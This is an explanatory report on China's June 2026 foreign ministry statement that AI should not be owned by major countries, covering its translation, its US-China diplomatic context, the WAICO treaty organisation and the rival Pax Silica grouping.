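# China's June 2026 statement that AI should not be owned by major countries

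## What did Mao Ning say about AI, and what prompted it?

On 5 June 2026, Mao Ning, a spokeswoman for China's foreign ministry, said at a press conference in Beijing that artificial intelligence (AI) "should not be owned by major countries, still less dominated by ...". She was answering a reporter from CCTV, the Chinese state broadcaster, who had asked about Western commentary that treats AI as a contest between China and the United States. The remark, one sentence in an answer of about 150 words, sums up the position China has put to other governments since 2023, that every country should have a share in AI and that governments should work out its rules together instead of splitting into rival camps.

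The contest that the reporter asked about is partly over compute, the chips and data centres that companies use to train and run AI models. Building a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, takes a great deal of compute. One example is Mythos, which the American company Anthropic at first let only a limited group use. Some developers instead release open-weight models, whose trained parameters others can download and run under a licence. The Chinese start-up Moonshot AI did this in the summer of 2026 with Kimi K3, which China Daily's *Beyond the AI race* (2026) presented as new evidence of how fast China's frontier AI is advancing. Governments use export controls, which ban the sale or transfer of certain goods or technology abroad or require a licence for it. The United States applies them to advanced chips, and China has applied them to rare earths, a group of metals that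 electronics makers need.

### The question and the answer

The Chinese Foreign Ministry's official English transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on June 5, 2026* (2026), opens with a question from CCTV. The reporter said that some Western media see the AI race as a contest between China and the United States, which will probably lead to "greater bloc confrontation in technology". Bloc confrontation here means that states divide into rival camps, each with its own technology and suppliers. But the reporter also said that Chinese and American companies had started several joint programmes in fields including general-purpose AI models and robots, and that many people wanted more cooperation. The reporter then asked for China's view.

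The reporter named no Western outlet and no joint programme. Examples of the Western commentary are easy to find. Zhang (2026), writing for an Australian research institute on 12 May, described a shifting "technological battlefield" in the weeks before the two presidents met. The picture of a race also appears in Chinese state media. Wang (2026), in *Economists call for closer Sino-US AI cooperation*, argued for cooperation in the state-run China Daily but began by describing the two countries as they "race to expand" what their AI can do. The joint programmes are harder to identify. Global Times' *AI should not be owned by major countries* (2026) quoted a Chinese economist, Liu Gang, who listed robotics, open-source software and supply chains as fields of cooperation but named no company or deal.

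Mao began her answer by saying that AI is profoundly changing how people work and live and is "a new frontier for all humanity". Her sentence about major countries and rivalry came next. She then described China's approach as people-centred, open and inclusive, with the aim that AI should be "a force for good and for all".

As evidence, she cited three Chinese efforts: the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles from 2023; the World AI Conference, which China had by then held eight years in a row; and the proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China and other states founded in July. She said these were meant to build consensus through dialogue and create an "open, equal-footed, just, and non-discriminatory environment for AI development". She ended by saying that China hoped for deeper exchanges on governance at the upcoming conference in Shanghai.

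Mao came closest to a complaint with the word "non-discriminatory". Chinese officials regularly object to American limits on chip sales, and listeners who know this may well hear that objection in the word. But she did not mention chips, export controls or the United States in her answer. She also did not address the corporate programmes the reporter had raised, or the government dialogue on AI that Beijing and Washington had agreed to open three weeks earlier.

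The phrase "bloc confrontation" came from the CCTV reporter's question and does not appear in Mao Ning's answer. Zhao (2026), in *China calls for open, inclusive AI development amid concerns over bloc confrontation*, correctly attributes it to the question, but someone who saw only the headline could easily take it for Mao's. The phrase "Western hype" in the Global Times headline is the newspaper's, not hers.

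A general habit of politeness does not explain the silence about Washington. At the same press conference, Mao accused the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes the United States, of spying all over the world, and she urged the European Union to refrain from protectionist measures. The ministry has also used the phrase "bloc confrontation" itself. In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on March 26, 2026* (2026), her colleague Lin Jian said of an ammunition factory in the Philippines that the United States and its allies should not bring "bloc confrontation and conflict to the Asia Pacific". The ministry did not repeat the phrase when it was raised in connection with AI in early June.

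### What a question from state media indicates

The ministry holds these press conferences on working days and publishes transcripts in Chinese and English. The spokesperson takes questions from Chinese and foreign reporters, sometimes after making announcements. On 5 June the spokesperson took eight questions, three from Chinese outlets and five from foreign ones. A spokesperson speaks for the government, so even a short answer counts as a statement of position.

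Questions from Chinese state media often let the spokesperson say something the ministry already wants to say. In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on June 2, 2026* (2026), Mao announces a trip by the vice president, and CCTV immediately asks about its background and China's expectations. On 17 June, a CCTV reporter asked what message China hoped to send with a white paper on global governance that it had released that morning (外交部, 2026, ministry transcript in Chinese). Lin Jian gave a long reply full of figures and mentioned in passing that China was hurrying to set up the AI cooperation organisation.

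The closest parallel to the AI question came a day earlier. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on June 4, 2026* (2026) records a question in which CCTV cited a European view that trade with China is unsustainable and Europe should reduce its exposure. CCTV contrasted this with a survey in which 68 percent of European companies were staying in China or expanding there. Mao called the companies' conduct a "strong rebuttal" of the European view. The AI question has the same structure, with a gloomy claim from abroad followed by contrary facts and an open invitation to comment.

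Less convenient questions can get less informative answers. At the March briefing, The Paper, a Shanghai news site, asked about China's progress in AI. Lin had figures ready, saying China had more than 6,200 AI companies and a core AI industry worth over 1.2 trillion yuan. AFP, the French news agency, then asked about a report that China had barred two executives of the AI firm Manus from leaving the country. Lin said, "I'm not familiar with that," and referred the reporter to the competent authorities.

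So the ministry probably had an answer on AI ready on 5 June and welcomed the chance to give it. These transcripts don't show whether anyone at the ministry suggested the question, and a sympathetic reporter could have written it unprompted. State media don't always go first. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on June 9, 2026* (2026) opens with questions from the Russian channel RT and the South Korean agency Yonhap. Foreign reporters also get firm answers that sound prepared, as Reuters did on 5 June when it asked about a disputed shoal in the South China Sea. The AI answer is worded carefully enough to read as policy, whoever thought of the question.

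### The Chinese text and its translations

Mao spoke in Chinese, and her sentence differs from the ministry's English translation in ways that affect what she can fairly be held to. *外交部：人工智能不是大国专利 更不应滑向竞争对抗* (孙 and 董, 2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua, gives both the question and her answer in Chinese. The table compares key phrases from that report with the ministry's translation and two others from Chinese state media, one from China Daily and one from Xinhua's short English report, *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026).

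| Chinese, as in 孙 and 董 | Close translation | Ministry's English | Other English versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 中美争霸 (question) | China and the US fighting for supremacy | "a contest between China and the U.S." | "China-US rivalry" (Zhao) |
| 新课题 | a new question or problem | "a new frontier" | "a new challenge" (Xinhua); "a new issue" (Zhao) |
| 不是大国的专利 | is not the exclusive preserve of major countries | "should not be owned by major countries" | "not the exclusive domain" (Xinhua); "not the exclusive preserve" (Zhao) |
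| 更不应滑向竞争对抗 | still less should it slide into competition and confrontation | "still less dominated by contest and rivalry" | "nor should it slide into an arena of confrontation" (Xinhua) |

Most of the trouble comes from the word 专利 (zhuanli). It literally means "patent", but in everyday speech it also means something that one group has all to itself, as when a Chinese speaker says that romance is not the 专利 of the young. Mao used the word in this everyday sense, and three translations convey that sense rather than ownership. China Daily uses "exclusive preserve" and Xinhua uses "exclusive domain". Синьхуа's *ИИ не является ни монополией крупных стран, ни ареной конфронтации* (2026), from Xinhua's Russian service, uses "monopoly" in the headline and "prerogative" in the text.

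The official English version changes "is not" to "should not be" and exclusivity to ownership. The Chinese is grammatically a statement of fact, which one can check by asking whether smaller countries have AI of their own. But a speaker who says that something "is not" anyone's preserve usually means that it ought not to be, so the first change affects the meaning less than the grammar suggests. The second change matters more. Read strictly, the English says that major countries, including China, should own no AI at all, which is an odd rule that nothing in the Chinese calls for. The sensible reading of both versions together is that major countries should not keep AI to themselves.

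In the English sentence, "dominated" refers to domination by contest and rivalry, but anyone who skims it may make a different mistake and think Mao warned against domination *by* major countries. The Chinese has no word for domination. It uses 滑向, "slide towards", which describes a drift that someone could still stop, whereas "dominated" describes a condition.

The ministry's English translation of the exchange is somewhat milder than the Chinese. The question used 争霸, a strong term for a fight over supremacy that Chinese editors have also used in headlines, such as *全球人工智能竞赛进入“中美争霸”？* (2026) in 新京报 (the Beijing News). The ministry translated it as "contest". It translated 对抗 ("confrontation") in Mao's answer as "rivalry", which hides a link between the question and the answer. The reporter's phrase was 阵营对抗 ("bloc confrontation"), and Mao's was 竞争对抗, which repeated "confrontation" but dropped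 "bloc". In the official English, the word the question and answer share is "contest".

The ministry's English version translates Mao's 新课题, a plain term for a new problem people have to work on, as "new frontier". The same English phrase appears in the title of People's Daily's *Making AI new frontier for China-U.S. cooperation* (2026), which had been published the day before. When China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, called AI a new frontier for cooperation later that month, he used a different Chinese term, 新疆域, according to 界面's *中国驻美大使：让人工智能成为中美合作的新疆域、人类创新发展的新阶梯* (2026). The ministry's translators may have been matching the newspaper's English, or they may just have wanted something warmer than "problem".

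The English wording took some hours to settle. Xinhua published a first Chinese report, *外交部：人工智能不是大国专利 更不应滑向竞争对抗* (曹 and 孙, 2026), at 15:21. China Daily's version, with "exclusive preserve", is timestamped 18:18, and the ministry's English transcript 18:26. By 22:26, Xinhua had adopted the ministry's sentence in *AI not owned by major countries* (2026). The Global Times article uses the official wording, but the page's summary for search engines still has "exclusive domain of major powers", presumably left over from an earlier draft. The official English is therefore the version of record and the one foreign readers will mostly see, but where it differs from the Chinese, the Chinese is the better guide to what Mao meant.

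### The weeks before

Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in mid-May explains much of the timing. He and Xi Jinping discussed AI and agreed to start a dialogue on it between their governments. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was the first to mention the dialogue. The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance* reported that Guo Jiakun, another foreign ministry spokesman, confirmed it on 19 May.

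The agreement revived a dormant channel for AI talks between China and the United States. According to a chronology in *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), by the state broadcaster 央视新闻, the two countries agreed to hold AI talks after a 2023 summit in San Francisco. The first session, in Geneva on 14 May 2024, covered the technology's risks and global governance. That November, in Lima, the two presidents affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* (肖, 2026), by Xiao Qian, who works on international security at Tsinghua University, points out that no official AI dialogue followed the Geneva session for two years. After the Beijing summit, the next step came only in September, when Xi and Trump met in Washington and set a session for November.

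DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum of specialists at Stanford University's project on Chinese technology policy, attributes AI's return to the agenda in good part to the model Mythos. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society writes that Chinese officials at first took the model's reported powers for American hype, or for a pretext to shut China out. Later they began to worry that American firms would build strong tools for cyberattack, deny China access to them, and leave Chinese telecom networks and infrastructure exposed. Paul Triolo, also of the Asia Society, writes that the model increased concern in both Beijing and Washington. These are analysts' interpretations, not official accounts. But if Lee is right, China had a practical reason to deny that AI is anyone's exclusive preserve, because it expected to be refused access to restricted models.

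The two sides settled little else in technology at the summit. Washington had approved sales to Chinese firms of the H200, an AI chip from the American company Nvidia, but Beijing was holding up the deal as it weighed a shortage of compute against its wish not to depend on American suppliers. The two governments also left open whether they would extend their truce on export controls. Junmin Wang of the University of Memphis, another contributor to the forum, called the meeting "almost unfruitful" on science and technology, though she saw value in the new bodies for managing disputes. Commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai was warmer, but it too valued the meeting for keeping a dialogue going rather than for any breakthrough.

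The People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, then took up the theme in a commentary published on 1 June, with an English version three days later. Tian (2026) summarised it in the South China Morning Post article *World does not want ‘AI Iron Curtain’, China’s Communist Party mouthpiece says*. The newspaper argued that the world did not want an "AI Iron Curtain" or a division of AI into rival spheres of influence, and that China and the United States, as the two major AI powers, should work together. It also accused "some people" in the United States of zero-sum thinking and of turning AI into a weapon through limits on investment, chip exports and cloud computing.

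On the same day, *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026) in China Daily reported experts' calls for joint work on AI risks. A day later, *开源之路，通向的是创新与共赢* (人民日报, 2026) in the People's Daily praised China's open-source AI. By Friday, the CCTV question was the latest in a week of such messages.

Mao's answer is milder than the commentary, listing Chinese initiatives where the newspaper listed American measures. They also seem to differ over competition. The commentary accepted it and wanted it to exist alongside cooperation, while Mao, in the Chinese text, warned against a slide into "competition and confrontation". The difference is probably smaller than it looks, since the two nouns run together in Chinese as 竞争对抗 and suggest hostile competition. Her tone may be milder because the foreign ministry has just agreed to talks with Washington and so has more reason for tact than a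 newspaper columnist does. This is a guess about motive, but it fits the omissions in her answer well.

### Which parts were new

Mao mostly used existing vocabulary. The Chinese text of the Global AI Governance Initiative, *全球人工智能治理倡议* (2023), already calls the governance of AI a shared 课题 for all countries, the same noun Mao used in June. It also contains the two slogans she used to describe China's approach, 以人为本 (putting people first) and 智能向善 (intelligence for good).

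The objection to a privileged owner also had precedents. In September 2024 the foreign minister, Wang Yi, told a meeting at the United Nations that AI should not serve as a tool for maintaining hegemony, according to Xinhua's *AI should not be used to maintain hegemony* (2024). Beijing usually uses "hegemony" to mean American dominance, so he was fairly clearly referring to the United States. In March 2026 Lin Jian made a similar point without singling out a country, calling AI "the common asset of humanity" and saying he hoped it would become an international public good.

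Mao's sentence falls between the two. Like Wang's, it denies a special claim to AI, but it denies it to "major countries" in general, which the earlier remarks did not do. Whether or not Beijing intended it, her wording applies to Chinese companies and Chinese controls as well as American ones, while Wang's line about hegemony did not call China's own conduct into question. China counts itself among the major countries. On 19 May Guo Jiakun described China and the United States together as major powers in AI, and the People's Daily did much the same on 1 June.

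Otherwise the statement brought no change of policy. It contained no new offer to other countries, and the July conference was already scheduled. China's tact about Washington was short-lived. Ng and Chan (2026), in *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*, reported from that conference on 17 July that Xi had again objected to the "overstretching" of national security. In their headline, they described him as chiding the United States for its curbs on sharing technology.

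## What does China propose in place of rivalry?

China offers developing countries training, a weather-warning tool, openly released AI models and a new international organisation headquartered in Shanghai. It has not offered them chips, a stated sum of money or a say in how companies build and release frontier models. Of the three efforts Mao Ning cited on 5 June, only the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is based on a treaty.

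### The Initiative and the Action Plan

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 at a Beijing forum on the Belt and Road, China's programme of building and lending abroad. China released the Global AI Governance Action Plan at the Shanghai conference on 26 July 2025. The two documents address many of the same issues, but the Initiative sets out China's principles, while the Action Plan lists work that governments, companies and research bodies could do together.

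The Initiative and the Action Plan both put access first. The Initiative says all countries have the same right to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system, and urges developers to share knowledge and make their technology open source. It also objects to exclusive groups that hold other countries back, and to monopolies and coercive measures that disrupt supply chains. It names no country, but the United States tightened its limits on AI chip sales to China that same week. The Action Plan is more practical. It calls for more clean power, networks, data centres and computing capacity, and for help so that the Global South (roughly, the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America) can use AI, but it doesn't say who would pay.

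Xinhua's *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opens by describing AI, in an unofficial translation, as something that can be "an international public good". Chinese officials use this phrase often and rather loosely, for anything useful that a country provides to others. Economists use "public good" more narrowly, for a good that nobody can be kept from using and that one person's use doesn't use up. A model that anyone can download comes close to meeting this definition, but a chip does not, because it can't work for one user while it is working for another.

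The Initiative's provisions on sovereignty mostly concern suppliers. They state that those providing AI in another country should obey its laws, and should not use AI to manipulate its public opinion or interfere in its politics. This protects small states from powerful foreign suppliers and equally protects governments that want to control what AI may tell their own citizens. The Initiative does not distinguish between the two cases. China's foreign ministry has since extended the idea to culture. In *Remarks by Sun Xiaobo, Coordinator for Artificial Intelligence Affairs*, Sun (2026) said that AI should not merely reflect the civilisation of one region or country, and that China helps other countries develop models in their own languages.

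On safety, the Initiative asks states to test and manage AI according to its level of risk, and asks developers to keep it under human control and make its workings open to review. The Action Plan also calls for sharing information about threats and preparing for emergencies. These are sensible requests, and Western governments have made similar ones. But neither document sets a threshold at which a model becomes too dangerous to release, or makes anyone responsible for checking.

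Both documents also support a role for the United Nations in governing AI. In 2023 China backed talks within the UN on creating an international institution to govern AI. The Action Plan backed a UN scientific panel on AI and a UN dialogue among governments, and in August 2026 Sun called both important platforms.

Neither text imposes legal duties on states or provides for reporting or penalties. The same is true of the China-led resolution on building AI capacity that the UN General Assembly adopted in 2024, since such resolutions are recommendations. It passed by consensus, with American support, so the US government evidently did not think it would have to change its export rules.

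### From proposal to treaty

WAICO went from announcement to signature in a little under a year. Premier Li Qiang proposed it at the Shanghai conference on 26 July 2025, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). Xi presented it to leaders of Asia-Pacific economies in South Korea on 1 November. He said it should provide public goods through cooperation on development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, and that AI should be "beneficial, safe and fair".

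Twenty-nine countries, including China, signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, and more have signed since. According to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. It aims to promote international cooperation and global governance, and to keep AI development "beneficial, safe and fair", as Xi put it in South Korea.

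Xinhua's Chinese service gave more detail on 19 July about what WAICO will do, citing unnamed "relevant parties". WAICO's priority will be building AI capacity in developing countries through policy exchanges, technical cooperation, staff training and joint research. It will also match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, encourage members to build open-source projects together, and help them use AI across their economies. It will support the UN's work, including the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology that UN members adopted in 2024.

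The matching service may be the most useful of these to a government with little AI of its own. It could also bring business to Chinese suppliers, who will presumably be well represented in an organisation that China founded and hosts.

RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a regional body for communications authorities in the former Soviet Union, lists somewhat different functions. It puts harmonising technical standards first, then making sure that different systems work together. Standards affect which companies' products a country can buy and connect to what it already has. If WAICO's members adopt standards that Chinese products already meet, Chinese companies will have an advantage in those markets. Xinhua's account of WAICO's priorities doesn't mention standards, so it's hard to tell how much weight the organisation will give them.

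Xinhua also assured governments that WAICO members remain free to cooperate with third parties and that joining will not place "unnecessary" constraints on their AI development. The freedom to cooperate with others matters to any country that also wants American technology. *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026) quoted George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, who said WAICO can be viewed as China's answer to Pax Silica, the AI supply chain grouping that the United States launched in late 2025. If Xinhua is right about the terms, a state could belong to both.

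The second assurance promises members few constraints, which leaves the organisation little power to constrain a dangerous model. The word "unnecessary" allows for some constraints, but Xinhua gave no example of a necessary one.

### Organs, voting and money

The official accounts summarise the agreement but do not reproduce it. Xinhua reported that it covers the organisation's purposes, principles, functions, structure, decision procedures and membership, but gave no details of the structure or procedures. Neither Xinhua nor the ministry, in its report of the signing, explained who will run WAICO, how members will vote, who will fund it, or how many must ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

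WAICO's voting rule matters most for the claim that AI should not belong to major countries. If each member had one vote and the majority decided, developing countries could outvote China. A consensus rule would give every member a veto, including China. Votes could also be weighted, as they are at the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in Beijing, where they depend largely on the capital each member puts in. China holds roughly a quarter of the votes there, enough to block the most important decisions. WAICO is not a bank, so this model seems less likely, though a large Chinese contribution to the budget could bring influence under any rule. Xinhua's statement that members will uphold "sovereign equality" suggests one vote each, but many organisations with unequal voting profess the same principle.

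### Ratification

A state normally signs a treaty to show that it intends to join, then binds itself through a further step such as ratification. China took that step on 6 November 2026, when the Standing Committee of its legislature, the National People's Congress, approved the agreement. The one-sentence decision adds no conditions.

Three days later, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun answered a question about it, according to the Shanghai business news outlet Yicai. He said that WAICO now had 38 founding members and that China, as initiator and host, had been the first to ratify, which showed its sincerity in moving the preparations forward. He said China would now work to get the organisation running, focusing on practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South, and that it hoped more countries would join.

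Guo's answer was more cautious than some earlier Chinese statements. Xi said in July that WAICO "has come into being", and Sun in August listed it among what China had already established. In November, Guo still spoke of preparations, gave no date for the start of operations, and didn't say whether the agreement was in force.

Russia came next. On 18 November, its government published a resolution signed by Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin accepting the agreement, according to the state broadcaster Vesti. The resolution instructs the foreign ministry to notify the Chinese government, which suggests that China keeps the official record of who has joined. States usually give that task to the host government or the UN.

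### WAICO and the United Nations

China calls the UN the main channel for governing AI, yet it has founded an organisation, WAICO, outside the UN. The day after the signing, a reporter from The Paper asked how WAICO related to the UN's own platform for AI governance. In China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (2026), Lin Jian replied that China was committed to governance under the UN framework and supported the UN's development goals. He did not describe a formal link. Xinhua reported two days later that WAICO would explore cooperation with the UN, so the two had probably not agreed on one.

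UN Secretary-General António Guterres did not treat WAICO as a rival to the UN. He attended the signing and, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), called the organization a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative. He also told the conference that a handful of countries or companies can't govern AI and that "every nation needs a seat at the table". This is close to Mao's position, and China can fairly cite it as support.

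A training and exchange body could easily supplement the UN's work, much as regional development agencies do. Rules would be more difficult, because Xi wants countries to align their governance rules and technical standards, and the UN dialogue exists partly to discuss such rules. If WAICO's members agree on theirs first, they would arrive at the UN with a shared position. Whether that helps or hurts would depend on which other countries have joined WAICO by then.

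### Xi's speech and its numbers

Xi gave the fullest statement of China's position at the opening of the Shanghai conference on 17 July 2026. *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), the report by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, organises his speech around openness, safety, respect between civilisations, and better global governance. Xi called for open source and sharing, and wanted countries to have laws, monitoring, early warnings and emergency plans to keep AI under human control. He also asked for a global framework, built on consensus, "at an early date".

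He was blunter about American policy than Mao had been in June, though he too named no country. He objected to the "overstretching" of national security and urged others to oppose putting one country's security above that of other countries. Ng and Chan quoted him as saying that AI should be a "symphony of global cooperation" and not a solo.

The speech also contained three pledges for the next five years:

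- China will provide developing countries with 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programmes.
- It will set up centres for cooperation on AI applications with six groupings: the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, the Arab League, the African Union, the Community of Latin American and Caribbean States, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and BRICS.
- It will enable 30 countries to use MAZU, a Chinese system that uses AI to warn of dangerous weather.

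The training pledge comes to 1,000 places a year, some of them in seminars. Spread over about 130 developing countries, that is fewer than eight places each. Eight trained people a year could still help a small ministry a lot, and might matter more than another declaration of principles, but they are far too few to give a country an AI workforce.

MAZU is perhaps the better offer, because a country can benefit from it without having an AI industry. Early warning of floods and storms saves lives, and poor countries often lack good forecasting. The ministry's report doesn't name the 30 countries or give the terms on which they will get the system. The centres are harder to judge, because the report gives no sites, budgets or equipment. China belongs to two of the six groupings, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and BRICS.

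The officials who presented China's June white paper, *More Just and Equitable Global Governance*, offered less on AI than Xi did a month later. Zhou Haibing, deputy head of China's main economic planning agency, said that China regularly runs exchanges and training for developing countries, promotes open source, and rejects closed development and technological monopolies (Zhao, 2026, *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body*). Zhao's report has no figures for any of this, while Xi's speech includes numbers that other governments could later check.

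### What Mao's four adjectives would require

Chinese officials have not given criteria for the "open, equal-footed, just, and non-discriminatory" environment that Mao described in June, but their other statements give some idea of what each term would mean in practice.

"Open" is the easiest to picture. On 9 July a Brazilian reporter asked Mao how China would deepen cooperation on open-source AI with developing countries. In the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on July 9, 2026* (2026), she says that "open-source and accessible AI is humanity's common asset" and cites the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen. This is narrower than Lin Jian's remark in March, which called all AI a common asset. Under Mao's wording, AI that isn't open need not be one. She also counted private companies' decisions to release open models as a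 Chinese contribution, but didn't promise that the companies would continue.

"Equal-footed" seems to refer to who makes the rules. Sun called for equal participation, equal decision-making and equal benefits for all countries. Equal participation is fairly simple to arrange by giving each state a seat, but equal decision-making is much harder. A few companies currently make the most important decisions about frontier AI, and a vote among states changes nothing unless governments make those companies comply.

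The closest legal model for "non-discriminatory" is trade law. Members of the World Trade Organization must generally give all other members the best terms they give to any one of them, and they generally may not ban exports. But a member may depart from these rules to protect its essential security interests, and the United States defends its chip controls on security grounds. When China complained to the organisation about the controls in December 2022, the United States replied that trade judges should not decide questions of national security. Xi's complaint about "overstretching" is in effect an objection to how widely the United States uses the security exception.

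If governments applied the principle strictly, the seller's government could not block a sale because of the buyer's nationality. Anthropic would have to consider a Chinese telecoms company's request for Mythos on the same terms as an American one's. No government with serious security worries is likely to accept that, and China has export controls of its own. A weaker version looks more realistic. Governments could still refuse a sale, but only on the basis of what the buyer does or might do with the technology, under published criteria that apply to everyone. Even this would be a large change, because American controls on AI chips depend heavily on the country the buyer is in.

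"Just" implies more than equal treatment. Xi spoke of preventing a "new historical injustice" in AI, apparently meaning that poor countries missed the gains of earlier industrial revolutions and could miss these too. Equal treatment alone won't prevent that, because a country with unreliable electricity gains very little from the right to buy chips on the same terms as everyone else. It would need better terms or outright help. Trade law addresses this problem by letting rich countries give poor ones special preferences. China's training places and weather tool provide this kind of help on a small scale.

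### What is on offer and what is not

The table compares China's offers, as Xi, the foreign ministry and Xinhua have described them, with the details they have not supplied.

| Item | What China has offered | What the official accounts leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 5,000 places over five years | Length of courses, places for each country |
| Tools | MAZU for 30 countries | Names of the countries, price and terms |
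| Models | Support for open source, with DeepSeek and Qwen as examples | Any promise that future models will be open |
| Regional centres | Centres with six groupings | Sites, budgets, equipment |
| A forum | WAICO, with an invitation to all countries | Voting rules, funding, starting date |
| Chips and compute | A general call for more computing capacity | Any number of chips or hours of computing time |
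| Money | No stated sum | A fund or a formula for contributions |
| Control of frontier models | Talks on common rules and standards | Any vote or veto over training or release |

The lack of chips weakens the offer of open models. Ng and Chan reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3, which came out during the conference, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even heavily compressed, to half a byte per parameter, the model fills 1.4 trillion bytes, about the total memory of ten Nvidia H200 chips, and running it takes more. Anyone may download it, but few institutions in a poor country could run it themselves. They could rent computing time abroad, which would again make them dependent on a foreign supplier, or use one of the many smaller open models, which are less capable but run on ordinary equipment. The smaller models are probably good enough for many everyday uses.

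China has an obvious reason not to promise chips, since its own companies are short of them. It does have hardware to sell, such as the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, a large AI computing system that Huawei showed at the same conference. WAICO's matching service might one day help members buy such equipment, but that would be ordinary trade. Neither the ministry's report of the speech nor Xinhua's summary of WAICO's priorities includes a commitment to reserve computing capacity for developing countries.

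China has also not offered other governments a share in controlling frontier models, including Chinese ones. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, assistant foreign minister Liu Bin described WAICO as a platform for building trust, consensus and cooperation. On that description, a member could argue in Shanghai that a model is too dangerous to release, or that a company should share it more widely, and other members might agree. The company would not have to comply unless its own government required it to.

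An open-weight release gives a government a different sort of control. Once it has downloaded the model, the government can inspect it, adapt it to local languages and keep using it even if the developer changes its mind. But the government still has no influence over what the developer trains next or whether the next model will be open.

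## Which governments have joined China's plan, and which have not?

Thirty-eight countries, most of them in Asia, Africa and Latin America, have become founding members of WAICO. The United States, India, Japan and the larger European countries have not joined, and many of them belong to the American-led Pax Silica. Kazakhstan is the only country known to be in both. Most United Nations members belong to neither group.

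### The members of WAICO

Before the first 29 countries signed on 16 July, no country had formally announced that it would join, according to *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs named only a few of the signatories in its report. Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan each sent a deputy prime minister, Indonesia sent its coordinating minister for economic affairs, and Russia sent a deputy head of the presidential staff.

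The fullest list is in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), published by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese policy on technical standards. It names the original 29 countries as twelve in Asia, ten in Africa, and Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela.

Eight more countries signed two weeks later, bringing the total to 37. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that Dominica, a small Caribbean state, signed on 30 July, and that Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed the next day. Brunei and Togo sent ministers, while the others signed through their embassies in Beijing. IT之家's *我国正推动世界人工智能合作组织实体化运行进程，已有 38 国作为创始成员国加入* (2026) reported that China's planning agency counted 38 countries by 3 November, so one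 more joined after SESEC drew up its list.

SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 members hold nearly half of the world's land and people. The population share looks high, since ordinary population figures put it at about two fifths. China alone accounts for more than two fifths of the members' combined population. SESEC also notes that most members have limited technological abilities. They can offer WAICO markets and diplomatic support, but few can provide chips or advanced models.

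The members are politically mixed. Russia, Iran and Cuba are under heavy American sanctions. But the United States has designated Brazil, Kenya and Pakistan major non-NATO allies, a status that eases defence cooperation. Vietnam and Indonesia have worked for years to stay on good terms with both China and the United States.

The United States and China agreed in May to hold talks on AI, two months before any country signed up to China's venture. That timing doesn't support very well the view, which Asia Times (2026) reported among Chinese state media and commentators, that Washington wanted the talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand, particularly after 28 countries had joined the venture.

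### What Pax Silica is

Pax Silica covers everything that goes into AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the American technology think tank ITIF, lists seven countries that signed the founding Declaration at the launch in December 2025: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026, the Declaration had 25 signatories.

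Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *MDDI Statement on Singapore’s Participation at the Pax Silica Summit* (2025) calls the Declaration "non-binding". According to Startmag's *All about Pax Silica, the American anti-China alliance for artificial intelligence*, signatories agree that reliable supply chains are indispensable to their economic security. They say they will work together across the whole chain, reduce "excessive dependencies", coordinate on the security of investments, and counter dumping and overcapacity. Western governments often complain of dumping and overcapacity by Chinese industry.

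The grouping also has funded projects. Jacob Helberg, the US undersecretary of state who designed Pax Silica, listed several in an interview reported in Prokerala's *AI security* (2026). They include $50 million in aid for Panama to set up an AI logistics platform, and an advanced manufacturing course developed with Stanford University. The logistics scheme, called Pax Pass, is meant to speed members' high-value AI goods through Panama with pre-approved processing and cargo checks. Another planned project is a 4,000-acre industrial zone in the Philippines.

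The non-binding grouping has announced projects with budgets and sites, while the treaty-based WAICO has mostly announced intentions. This may change once WAICO, which is seven months younger, has a budget.

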